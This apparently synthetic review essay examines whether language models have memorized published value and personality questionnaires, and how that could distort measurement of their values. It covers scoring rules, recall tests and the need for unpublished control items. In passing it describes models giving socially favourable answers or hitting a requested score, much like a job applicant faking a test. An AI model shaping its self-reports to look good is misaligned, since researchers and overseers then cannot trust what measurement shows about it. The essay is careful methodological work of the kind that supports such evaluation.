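# Memorized questionnaires and training-data contamination in measuring the values of language models

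## Value questionnaires, public surveys and what language models learn from text

Language models are programs that produce text. To find out which values that text expresses, researchers usually give a model a questionnaire that psychologists or pollsters wrote for people and score its answers by the ordinary rules. This produces a profile, which might show a high score for benevolence and a low one for power. Most of these questionnaires have been freely available online for years, along with their scoring rules and the average scores of people who took them, so a model's training data may well include them. To judge whether that spoils the measurement, readers need to know what the questionnaires look like and how a model learns from text.

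An instrument is a published questionnaire or survey with fixed items, answer options and scoring rules. An item is one question or statement in it. The construct is the value, trait or attitude that the item's writer wanted to measure.

### The main instruments

The most common value questionnaires rest on a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) defines values as desirable goals that people rank by importance and carry from one situation to another. Honesty is a value because it can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an opinion about defence spending is an attitude because it concerns one particular thing. Answers to attitude items also shift with circumstances. Schwartz cites a study in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a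 four-item survey measure changed how many people counted as materialists.

Schwartz distinguishes ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, and universalism is concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement next to each other and conflicting values such as power and universalism on opposite sides.

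The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures all ten of Schwartz's basic values. Each item briefly describes a person, and respondents report how much that person is like them. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains the indirect format: people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognize them when they compare themselves with somebody else. The European Social Survey, a poll conducted across Europe every two years, has included the 21-item version (PVQ-21) since 2002 under the name Human Values Scale. It takes two to five minutes. Because it is so short, it measures each value with only two items (three for universalism), and the scores are noisy. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items for one value agree with each other, averages 0.57 for the PVQ-21 and 0.64 for the 40-item version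 (PVQ-40), where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) measures five "foundations" of moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to their judgment of right and wrong. In the other half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Two extra items, one about being good at math, serve only to catch people who are not paying attention. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor, the MFQ-2, developed from a new pool of items and data from 25 populations. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions).

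Much of the evidence about memorized questionnaires comes from the Big Five Inventory, a test of personality rather than values. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) used it and three other inventories to test what models can recall. The inventory measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, and each item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who..."

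In the Defining Issues Test (DIT), the respondent reads a moral dilemma. In one example, summarized in *About the DIT* by the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. The respondent decides what the father should do, then rates and ranks a list of considerations by their moral importance. The main score is based on these ratings and rankings. The older version, the P-score, is the proportion of selected considerations that appeal to shared ideals and fair procedures rather than personal advantage or existing rules. The newer N2 score also measures how much lower the respondent rates the self-interested considerations than those based on shared ideals and fair procedures. The list includes a few lofty-sounding but meaningless considerations to detect people who are faking a high score.

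| Instrument | Constructs | Items | Answer scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | Ten values | 40 | Six options, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" |
| PVQ-21 | The same ten values | 21 | The same six options |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Five moral foundations | 30, plus 2 attention checks | 0 to 5, for relevance or agreement |
| MFQ-2 | Six moral foundations | 36 | 1 to 5, for how well the statement describes the respondent |
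| Big Five Inventory | Five personality traits | 44 | 1 to 5, from strong disagreement to strong agreement |
| DIT-2 | Kinds of moral reasoning | Five dilemmas, each with 1 decision, 12 ratings and 4 rankings | Choice, rating and ranking |

Unlike value questionnaires, opinion surveys are mostly used to report what share of a country or group chose each answer. A study of a language model can then compare the model's answers with those shares. The World Values Survey, which a network of social scientists has run in waves since 1981, asks people in dozens of countries about family, religion, politics and trust. The General Social Survey has questioned American adults since 1972, and the Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, surveys both Americans and people abroad. The answer options vary by question and may be yes or no, four grades of importance, or ten steps from "never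 justifiable" to "always justifiable".

### From answers to scores

One of the two power items in the PVQ-21, as printed in the scale's documentation from GESIS, a German social-science institute, describes a woman who thinks it is important to be rich and wants a lot of money and expensive things. The options run from 1, "very much like me", to 6, "not like me at all". Suppose a respondent chooses 5, "not like me". Because low numbers mean similarity, the scorer reverses the scale by subtracting every answer from 7, so the 5 becomes a 2. The other power item is about wanting respect and wanting people to do what one says. If the respondent chooses 3, "somewhat like me", that becomes a 4, and the power score is the mean of 2 and 4, which is 3.

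To compare people, GESIS also recommends centring the scores by subtracting each respondent's average over all 21 items. If that average is 4.5, the centred power score is −1.5, and power matters less to this person than most other things. Centring corrects for people who mark everything high. Someone who answers "very much like me" 21 times scores 6 on every value before centring and 0 after.

All 21 portraits describe a person who holds the value in question. The Big Five Inventory also has reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the construct. The PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* for the inventory lists both "Is talkative" and "Is reserved" under extraversion. A respondent who agrees with both, marking 4 each time, gets a 4 for the first and a 2 for the second, because the scorer subtracts answers to reversed items from 6. Sixteen of the 44 items are reverse-keyed. They help counter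 response bias, the tendency to choose one end of the scale or one option whatever the item says. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything gets a 5 on the five ordinary extraversion items and a 1 on the three reversed ones, for an average of 3.5. That is close to the middle of the scale, whereas without reversed items the respondent would have scored as an extreme extravert.

### Giving an instrument to a model

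In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2023) assume that training text carries traces of its many writers' values and biases, and that a model acquires something like them. If so, a questionnaire designed for people can reveal them in the model. The researchers speak of a model's traits only as a metaphor.

*Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022) was one of the first attempts. Miotto and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the PVQ-21 and the 60-item HEXACO personality inventory. Each PVQ prompt contained the instructions, the six answer options, one portrait and the cue "Response:", which GPT-3 completed with a number. The portraits said "they" where the original says "he" or "she". The researchers sent each item separately, 100 times at each of ten settings of the temperature, which controls how random the output is. They added a run at temperature zero, where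 the output does not vary. They then inverted and averaged the answers as they would for a person.

When Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 a values questionnaire one item at a time, it rated every value as important. Its mean ratings ranged from 4.51 for conformity to 5.95 for benevolence, on a scale that ends at 6. They remark that it is hard to imagine a person who prizes tradition and conformity as well as self-direction and stimulation. So they repeated the test, this time including the earlier items and GPT-3's answers in each prompt. Conformity fell to 2.17, security from 5.87 to 2.69 and power from 5.34 to 2.92, while self-direction and benevolence remained high, at 5.42 and 5.30. Since the items and the model were the same in both tests, a large part of the first profile came from asking the questions one at a time.

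Miotto and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with people needs correcting. They took the human averages from the GESIS table of norms, where six of the ten labels seem to have shifted by one place. The table lists 3.54 for security, but that is the average of the two power items. The item means on the same GESIS page give about 4.8 for security. With the corrected figures, GPT-3 with memory scores about two points below people on security, rather than less than one point below as the table suggests. It also no longer scores higher than people on hedonism, because its score is 4.01 and the human average is about 4.02, not 3.64.

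Later studies follow the same basic procedure with more models and languages. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages and compared their answers with the human answers that Atari and colleagues had collected.

### How a model learns from text

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text, 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's case (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A page containing the Big Five Inventory and its scoring key is treated the same way as any other text.

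After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, in which they train it on requests paired with suitable replies and usually also on judgments of which of two replies is better. This training alone can change how the model answers a questionnaire. For example, an assistant trained to be helpful will probably agree that it "Is helpful and unselfish with others" (item 7 of the Big Five Inventory), even if the inventory was not in its pretraining text.

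The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered a model's training data. For most of these instruments, the cutoff cannot rule out exposure during training. The Big Five Inventory dates from the 1990s, the PVQ-21 from 2002 and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 2008, all before the first large language models. The MFQ-2 article came out in 2023, so a model with a 2021 cutoff cannot have trained on it.

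A language model can memorize a text from its pretraining data word for word, so that given the first three items of an inventory, it produces the fourth exactly. This is most likely for texts that recur in many identical copies. A model can also learn what texts say without memorizing their wording. For example, many articles report, each in its own words, that American liberals score somewhat higher than conservatives on care and fairness and lower on loyalty, authority and purity. A model trained on those articles could state this finding, and even answer in line with it, without being able to reproduce a single item. It could also recite an item perfectly without being able to score it.

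### Where the instruments appear in public text

Complete scoring guides are easy to find. The GESIS page has all 21 items, the key, the rules for inverting and centring, and averages from 54,673 people in 29 countries. Schwartz's repository has the PVQ-40 in 36 language versions and the PVQ-21 in 35, with coding instructions for both. The Moral Foundations sheet explains how to score oneself and lists the averages of politically moderate Americans, which range from 20.5 out of 30 for fairness to 12.6 for purity. The Big Five Inventory and its key appear in the PhenX Toolkit, a catalogue of research measures, and in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, a handout on a university website. The two copies differ on item 42, "Likes to cooperate with others", which the handout includes in the agreeableness key and PhenX leaves out.

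Test websites add more copies of the questionnaires. Colby College's page *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* posts the items and scoring key of the successor to the Big Five Inventory and links to an online version of the test. The University of Texas page *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, on short forms of the PVQ-40, quotes a sample portrait just above the scoring rule. For the opinion surveys, the main sources are codebooks, which give the exact wording and answer options of every question, and tables of results by country, year and group. Newspapers and research articles repeat these results.

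Research papers and their appendices also reprint questionnaire items, and since 2022 some have included models' answers. Miotto and colleagues printed three PVQ-21 items beside GPT-3's responses and put every prompt and response online. A later model may therefore have trained on an earlier model's completed questionnaire.

The Defining Issues Test is a partial exception because its scoring key is not public. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, researchers cannot score the DIT-2 themselves. The Center scores it for $5.50 per participant, and for the older DIT-1 it sells a manual that covers only the P-score. But the Center's website has summaries of the dilemmas, and *Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2023) reports norms from 73,740 respondents, so the typical results are public.

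## What contamination means when a question has no right answer

On an ability test, the harm from earlier exposure is easy to describe. In one well-known puzzle, a patch of lilies doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days. Asked how long it takes to cover half the lake, many people say 24 days, and Miotto and colleagues mention that GPT-3 gave the same wrong answer. The right answer is 47. A newer model that answers 47 may have worked it out, or its training text may have included the puzzle with its solution. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running psychological experiments on language models, reports that human-like reasoning errors common in earlier models have largely disappeared from later ones, and it leaves both explanations open.

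A researcher can distinguish reasoning from recitation by changing the numbers in the puzzle. If the lilies cover the lake in 30 days instead of 48, a model that reasons will output 29, while a model that recites the memorized answer will still output 47. This works because contamination shifts ability scores in a known direction, upward, and because the changed puzzle also has a correct answer.

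A value item has no right answer. When a model marks "very much like me" for a portrait of someone who wants everybody treated equally, there is no leaked solution to inflate the score. But the answer may depend on what people have written about the questionnaire, while the researcher takes it as a sign of how the model handles equality in general. This could raise the score, lower it, or leave it unchanged. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attempts to measure psychological traits in models, includes both problems in its definition of contamination. A model that saw the test items in training may perform better than its abilities warrant, or it may reproduce memorized patterns that hide its traits.

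### How researchers raised the concern

Miotto and colleagues stated the problem in 2022 as a limitation of their own GPT-3 results. They thought it plausible that both of their questionnaires were in GPT-3's training data. If so, GPT-3's profile might be a by-product of exposure to the items. Or it might come from what psychologists call demand characteristics, the cues from which a participant works out which answers a study expects. In GPT-3's case, the cues would be scientific articles that describe a typical personality profile. Miotto and colleagues suggested unpublished or rephrased items as a fairer test, but acknowledged that nobody has validated such items, that is, checked that they measure what they are supposed to.

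In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues wrote that many studies copied prompts from psychology articles without changing the wording or the order of the tasks, so a model could simply reproduce token sequences it already knew. They advised researchers to keep the structure of a task but change its wording, characters and actions. This advice covers questionnaires as well as puzzles. But the study they cite for it, by Emami and colleagues, is about Winograd-style tasks, in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Those tasks have correct answers, so the study cannot show that anything similar happens to answers about values.

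In a 2024 revision of *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and colleagues add that a model's answers to questionnaires about personality and morality change greatly with the prompt. They would therefore treat a result as a property of that model under one set of instructions, not of the model in general. This caution would apply even if the questionnaire had never appeared in the model's training data.

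Ye and colleagues list contamination as one of many threats to validity. They discuss it under content validity, which is about whether the items cover the whole construct. They also warn that the usual remedy, rewording items or writing new ones, may miss part of the construct or bring in something irrelevant, and that researchers rarely check for this. Other threats on their list don't involve memorization. For example, some models favour whichever option is labelled "A", and many choose the socially approved answer. Ye and colleagues also describe a review of 25 studies by Löhn and colleagues, who included keeping the items secret among their requirements for a valid test and found that researchers often overlooked those requirements. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also mentions contamination alongside other concerns, namely models' lack of lived experience and the need for reliable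 measures.

### Four kinds of exposure

How contamination could move an answer depends on which text the model met.

First, the training data may contain the text of the items. A blank questionnaire has statements and answer options but no answers, so it doesn't push a model towards "like me" or "not like me". Exposure to it might make the model's answers more consistent between runs. It might also lead the model to treat the prompt as a psychological test and produce the sort of answers that people give in tests. A researcher couldn't predict the direction of either effect from the items alone. Only a completed copy, such as a worked example in a tutorial, would pull the model towards a particular option.

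The scoring rules are more informative, because they link every item to a construct and every option to a number. A model that has retained them could choose its answers to produce a given score. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* found that some models come close when a researcher tells them which score to aim for. But the rules don't specify which score is desirable. A model most likely learns that from instruction tuning, which rewards replies that people approve of. A model that had learned both would score higher on benevolence and lower on power. It would also handle reverse-keyed items correctly, for example by disagreeing with "Is reserved" when using the key to appear sociable. Yet Ye and colleagues report a study by Sühr and colleagues in which models often agreed with both an item and its reversed counterpart. Response bias explains that pattern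 better than knowledge of the key does.

People's published results would pull a model's answers towards the human average. GPT-3's answers to the PVQ-21 allow a rough check. GPT-3 with memory scored 5.39 for universalism and 2.17 for conformity, while the international averages are 4.82 and 4.19, so it was not simply copying these averages. Miotto and colleagues also list the German averages, 4.97 and 3.80, which are not much closer. Published results could still matter when a researcher tells a model to answer as an American conservative, since it may then draw on the scores published for conservatives.

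Training on reports of how earlier models answered would pull a model's scores towards those models' profiles, which can be the opposite direction from the pull of people's answers. GPT-3 without memory averaged 5.92 on universalism. A later model that would otherwise score 5.4 would move up if it had absorbed GPT-3's results and down if it had absorbed people's. Later models may also have been trained on summaries of such studies. Ye and colleagues report that language models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. A model trained on that sentence might produce the same profile because of it, and the next review would then count the result as further confirmation. The reports conflict on conformity, where GPT-3 with memory scored very low, so nobody can predict the direction of the effect without knowing which report influenced the model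 more.

### The argument in five steps

The claim that contamination spoils a measurement of values rests on five premises:

1. The instrument, its scoring rules or its results were in the model's training data.
2. The model retained them.
3. The model uses what it retained when it answers.
4. This moves its answer away from the one it would give to an equivalent but unfamiliar question.
5. That other answer is the better measure of the model's values.

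Much of the published evidence concerns premises 1 and 2. *GenPT* (2026), for example, examines projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets a person's description of an ambiguous picture. The researchers showed such pictures to several models that can process images and asked each model whether it had seen the picture before, whether the picture came from a famous psychological test, and which trait it was meant to assess. They found strong evidence of contamination at every level of questioning and concluded that the models had most likely trained on the pictures.

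Even if that is right, it does not follow that a model describes a familiar picture differently from a new one, which premise 4 requires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* likewise leaves the effect on the models' ordinary scores to future work.

Premise 3 can fail even when premises 1 and 2 hold. An atheist may know a hymn by heart without believing it. Similarly, a model might be able to recite the portrait of the person who wants to be rich and still base its rating on everything else it has learned about wealth.

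Premise 4 involves a comparison, so testing it requires a control. Hagendorff and colleagues explain that a behaviour is evidence for a trait only if the experimenter has excluded other explanations for the behaviour. Here the control is a question that measures the same thing but was not in the model's training data. Writing one is hard because a new question may differ from the old one in meaning as well as in familiarity. Even a good control is not enough, because we should expect some difference between an old item and its replacement even without contamination. Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes in wording or option order shifted models' answers.

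A fair test therefore also measures how much the answers differ between two new versions. Suppose that replacing a published item with a new one shifts the average rating by 0.6 points, and replacing that new item with another new one shifts it by 0.5. Familiarity can then account for only about 0.1 points of the first shift. Without the second comparison, a researcher would have attributed all 0.6 points to contamination.

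### Whether the unfamiliar answer is the better one

Premise 5 looks obvious, but it is the one most open to dispute.

One objection is that all of a language model's values come from text, so removing the influence of text would leave nothing to measure. If a model favours equality, it learned to do so from novels, court rulings and forum posts, and later from replies that its developers rewarded. Articles about the PVQ-21 are more text of the same kind, so why should their influence count as a distortion when the influence of the novels counts as the model's values?

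The best reply is that the origin of an answer matters less than how far it carries over to other situations. Researchers measure values to learn how a model will behave elsewhere, and Schwartz also defines values as holding across situations. Suppose a model has learned from pages about the PVQ-21 to mark "very much like me" for the equality portrait. If it now also gives more egalitarian advice to a manager dividing bonuses, the pages have changed its values and the questionnaire records the change correctly. If its advice is the same as before, the mark shows only how the model answers the questionnaire.

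Research on models' internal mechanisms gives this reply some support. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Han and colleagues, who found that models express values through two partly separate mechanisms, one for values learned in training and one for values that a prompt instructs the model to display. Two identical answers can therefore have different causes, and it makes sense to ask which cause produced a given answer. But the study does not separate memory of a questionnaire from a general tendency, and both may well belong to the first mechanism because both come from training.

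The reply also turns premise 5 into an empirical claim, because answers to unfamiliar questions are then better only if they predict behaviour better. It is far from certain that they do. *The Personality Illusion* reports that models' descriptions of themselves diverge from their behaviour, and Ye and colleagues cite studies in which values measured with fixed answer options often differed from those the models expressed in conversations with people. If questionnaires in general predict behaviour poorly, an unfamiliar questionnaire may be no better than a memorized one.

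Results from new items can also be hard to interpret. Schroeder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that different models gave very different responses to novel items, and took this as a sign of unreliability. They were studying whether models can stand in for human participants, not what values the models themselves have. Still, wide disagreement between models could mean that their values differ, or only that new items produce more erratic answers, so using an unfamiliar item does not necessarily remove the noise and leave the true value.

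A second objection is that familiarity with a questionnaire does not disqualify people from answering it, so it should not disqualify a model. Psychologists often give the same people the same questionnaire twice to find out how stable the scores are, and they count similar answers in the questionnaire's favour. A lecturer who has taught the PVQ for twenty years can still fill it in honestly.

One answer is that the lecturer can draw on more than the literature, such as her memories of what she chose when money and friendship conflicted. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that text-only models have no senses and no experience of that kind. This difference is real, but a model has learned from an enormous amount of text besides the PVQ, and its general tendencies may well outweigh a few hundred copies of one questionnaire.

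A more convincing answer is that familiarity does little harm when a person has no reason to mislead, but a lot when a job applicant has studied the scoring key. A model isn't applying for a job, but instruction tuning could affect its answers in much the same way, which would make the applicant a better comparison than the lecturer. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' personality scores leaned towards the favourable end, with more extraversion and less neuroticism.

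This comparison also weakens the case for blaming contamination in particular, because an applicant can often tell which answer makes a good impression without seeing the key. If a model can too, newly written items would have the same fault as the published ones.

Premise 5 therefore holds only if a researcher who prefers the unfamiliar answer can show that it predicts what the model does outside questionnaires better than the familiar answer does. Until somebody has shown this, a gap between the two answers shows that the measurement is unstable, but not which answer is wrong.

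### Three models with the same answer

One PVQ-21 portrait describes a person who thinks that everyone in the world should be treated equally and have equal opportunities. Three imaginary models all respond "very much like me", which scores 6.

The egalitarian model generally favours equal treatment, a tendency it acquired from many kinds of text. The reciting model repeats typical results for this questionnaire that it memorized in training. These are probably the results of earlier models, since GPT-3's average of 5.92 fits the answer, while the human average of 4.82 would fit "like me" better. The recognizing model was never trained on the portrait, but the wording is plainly about equality, which most people approve of, so the model gives the approved answer.

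Their scores are identical, so the researcher has to ask something else. One useful option is a newly written portrait, such as one of a woman who thinks a cleaner and a company director should wait equally long for a hospital bed. Another is a task that does not look like a test. For example, a user who has 10 places on a training course and 30 employees, some of them part-time, asks the model to draft rules for choosing who goes. The user does not mention fairness or values.

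| Source of the first answer | New portrait about equality | Rules for the training places |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency (egalitarian model) | Strong agreement | Part-time staff get the same chance as the others |
| Memory of typical results (reciting model) | No particular answer to expect | No particular answer to expect |
| Recognition of the construct (recognizing model) | Strong agreement | No particular answer to expect |

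A researcher can use the new portrait to distinguish the reciting model from the other two, and the training places to distinguish the egalitarian model from the recognizing one. A single answer is weak evidence, since a model with no stored answer may agree with the new portrait by chance, because it agrees with nearly everything, or because it picks whichever option comes first, which on the PVQ-21 is "very much like me". The researcher can check for the last two patterns by adding a portrait of someone who thinks that some people deserve better chances in life than others, and by reversing the order of the options.

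A real model may well combine all three sources, and estimating how much each contributes takes many items. If the average rating is lower for the new portraits than for the published ones, the difference is an estimate of what memory adds, provided that the new portraits express the value just as strongly and that average ratings differ less between two sets of new portraits. The contribution of recognition is harder to estimate because a set of rules for a training course has no score from 1 to 6, so somebody first has to judge how egalitarian the rules are.

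## Testing whether a model can recall questionnaire items

The most direct way to check whether a model has memorized a questionnaire is to ask it for the text. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, by Jongwook Han and three colleagues at Seoul National University, is the main study to do this with value and personality questionnaires. They tested 21 models from six families on the Big Five Inventory, the PVQ-40, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They conclude that the Big Five Inventory and the PVQ-40 "exhibit strong contamination". Part of their evidence comes from tasks about constructs, scoring and target scores. Their two recall tasks support the conclusion for only a few models, and more clearly for the Big Five Inventory than for the PVQ-40.

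### Reciting an item from its number

In the recitation task, the prompt gives the name of an instrument and the number of an item, and tells the model to output the exact wording. For item 7 of the Big Five Inventory, the right output is "Is helpful and unselfish with others". The Seoul researchers did not require an exact match, because a model may remember what an item says and change a few words. They used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a is the list for the real item and b the list for the model's output, the cosine similarity of the two is

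cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of a and b, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. The researchers ran every prompt three times and averaged the results.

The average similarity over all models and instruments was 0.31. Any two texts on the same subject have some similarity, so the researchers also measured, as a baseline, how similar each item is to a short definition of its construct. For the power items in the PVQ-40, the definition is "Social status and prestige, control or dominance over people and resources." These definitions scored 0.32 on average, so the typical model's output was no more similar to the real items than a generic definition is.

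| Instrument | Average of the models | Definition baseline | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| PVQ-40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SD-3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| All four | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

On the PVQ-40, the average model scored below the baseline set by the definitions. Ten of the 21 models beat the baseline, but eight of them by 0.06 or less. On the Big Five Inventory, however, GPT-5 scored more than twice the baseline, and GPT-5 mini (0.58), GLM-4.5 (0.57) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.53) were also far above it. The two Llama 3.1 models had the lowest scores overall, 0.10 and 0.16.

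The researchers also had another model rate each output's similarity to the real item from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). GPT-5 averaged 5.74 on the Big Five Inventory, so when it answered at all, it nearly always produced the right item. On the PVQ-40 it averaged 2.77, between "moderately dissimilar" and "slightly dissimilar", and no other model did better. The term "strong contamination" therefore fits GPT-5's recall of the Big Five Inventory but overstates how well models recite the PVQ-40.

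The ratings also suggest that cosine similarity understates recall. A model that gets almost every item right should score close to 1, but GPT-5 scored 0.67, possibly because the opening "I see myself as someone who" appeared in either the stored item or the output but not both.

### Item numbers and refusals can hide recall

The definition baseline has an advantage over the models because each definition matches the item's construct, while a model gets only the item's number. Suppose a model has memorized all 40 portraits in order but is off by one, so it recites portrait 13 when asked for portrait 12. It would get a low score even though every output is an exact copy of a real item. Similarly, someone who knows all the words to a song may be unable to say the ninth line without starting from the beginning.

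Item numbers are also harder to learn than the items' wording, because they vary between copies. The PVQ-21 and the PVQ-40 share portraits but cannot give them all the same numbers, and scoring guides often group items by construct. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, items 6 and 22 are attention checks. A web page that omits them, or restarts the numbering for the second half, gives many items different numbers from those in the Seoul researchers' prompts. This may explain why the models did so badly on that questionnaire. A better test would be to prompt the model for the whole questionnaire and compare each line of the output with the closest real item.

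The researchers removed refusals before calculating the averages, so some scores rest on very few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has by far the highest similarity on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 0.95, but it refused 97% of the time, which leaves three answers out of 96. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused at least 93% of the time on every instrument.

A single refusal proves little, because it could mean that the model cannot recall the item or that its developer trained it not to reproduce published texts. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a study of reasoning that includes a recall test, GPT-5.4 at first refused to complete 4 of 30 well-known riddles. When the researchers repeated the request, it produced a completion every time.

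### Filling in a missing word

The masked-word task avoids both problems, because the model is given the rest of the item and has to supply only one word. A psychologist chose the most informative word in each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and the Seoul researchers replaced it with a blank. To check these choices, three more people picked keywords, and the four mostly agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers told the model that the sentence came from a psychological instrument but did not name the instrument. The score is the fraction of items the model completed with the correct word.

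| Instrument | Average of the models | 10th percentile | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| PVQ-40 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| SD-3 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| All four | 0.39 | not reported | 0.79 |

GPT-5 had the highest overall score, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.65), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.64) and GPT-5 mini (0.54). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to recite nearly all of the PVQ-40 but then filled in 82% of its missing words, so the refusals did not mean it was unable to recall the items. GPT-5 filled in 81% of the missing words in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but its recitations of that questionnaire were barely closer to the real items than the definitions were. This would be expected if GPT-5 could recall the items but not their numbers.

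But a model can also work out a missing word without having seen the item. If the blank replaces "rich" in the portrait of someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, anyone can fill it in from the rest of the portrait. Many PVQ portraits express the same idea twice in this way, which probably explains why the PVQ-40 has the highest average.

The 10th percentile does not separate guesses from memory, because about nine in ten models will score above it whatever they have memorized. The researchers chose it because they had no model known to have been trained without the items, and they advise caution in using it. The figure is more useful as a rough guide to how hard the blanks are to fill. Even models near the bottom fill in about 40% of the blanks in the PVQ-40, compared with 16% in the Big Five Inventory.

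The blanks in the Big Five Inventory are harder to fill than those in the PVQ-40 because the rest of the sentence often gives no clue. "Is talkative" and "Is reserved" both become "Is" followed by a blank, so even a model with perfect recall would have to guess which one was being tested. GPT-5's 84% on the Big Five Inventory is therefore better evidence of memory than its 88% on the PVQ-40.

### The missing control: items that nobody has published

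Researchers need items that the model cannot have seen to find out how much of a score comes from guessing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that no claim about memorization is valid without a comparison to such unseen text. They gave OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the passages. For passages written after the training cutoff, they estimated a success rate of 1.84%, about a quarter of the first figure. When the model had to produce 50 tokens instead of 10, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

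Short texts are easier to guess, and questionnaire items are very short. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, found the same pattern in maths problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, one version of Qwen2.5 appeared to recall the rest in 31.5% of cases when at most 8 words were missing, but in only 5.5% when at least 25 were. Models given the first 80% of recent contest problems completed 8.6% of them exactly, often because only a stock request such as "Find m+n" remained. Anand recommends that at least 15 words be missing, but hardly any item in the Big Five Inventory has that many words in total. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark with a similar completion test, leaves out every question of 150 tokens or fewer, a rule that would exclude every PVQ portrait.

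To separate memory from guessing, researchers could test several consecutive items together, or keep the items short and add a control. For the PVQ-40, the control would be unpublished portraits about the same ten values, with the same length and format. The same people would choose which words to mask in both sets, using the same rule. If a model correctly fills in 57% of the blanks in the published portraits and 50% in the unpublished ones, memory explains only about 7 percentage points. Unpublished portraits have no PVQ item numbers, so the recitation task would need a different prompt, such as showing the first sentence of each portrait and asking for the second.

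Cooper and colleagues also give a formula for testing a single item. If N is the number of unseen control texts and k is the number of them that score at least as high as the item, then

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If a published portrait scores higher than all 39 unpublished ones, p is 1/40, or 0.025. A small p means that a text the model had never seen would rarely score so high. With fewer than 19 unpublished portraits, p cannot fall to 0.05. If researchers test 40 items at that threshold, they should expect up to two false alarms on average. An item that fails the test may still be in the model's memory, because another prompt might have brought it out.

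Nobody has published such a control for the PVQ-40 or the Big Five Inventory. A rough substitute is to compare a model with models from other companies on the same items, as Anand also recommends. If they all succeed, the item is probably easy to guess. On the Big Five Inventory, GPT-5 supplied 84% of the missing words, while the median of the 13 models from other companies was 23%. On the PVQ-40 the figures were 88% and 53%. GPT-5's lead is larger on the Big Five Inventory, where the sentences contain few clues to the missing word. This suggests that GPT-5 recalls the items, since better guessing should give it the largest lead where sentences contain the most clues.

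### Do models recall popular instruments better?

The Seoul researchers suggest that the PVQ-40 and the Big Five Inventory show more contamination because more people write about them. As evidence, they give citation counts for a main paper on each instrument: 12,560 for the Big Five Inventory, 7,087 for the PVQ, 4,226 for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 3,369 for the SD-3.

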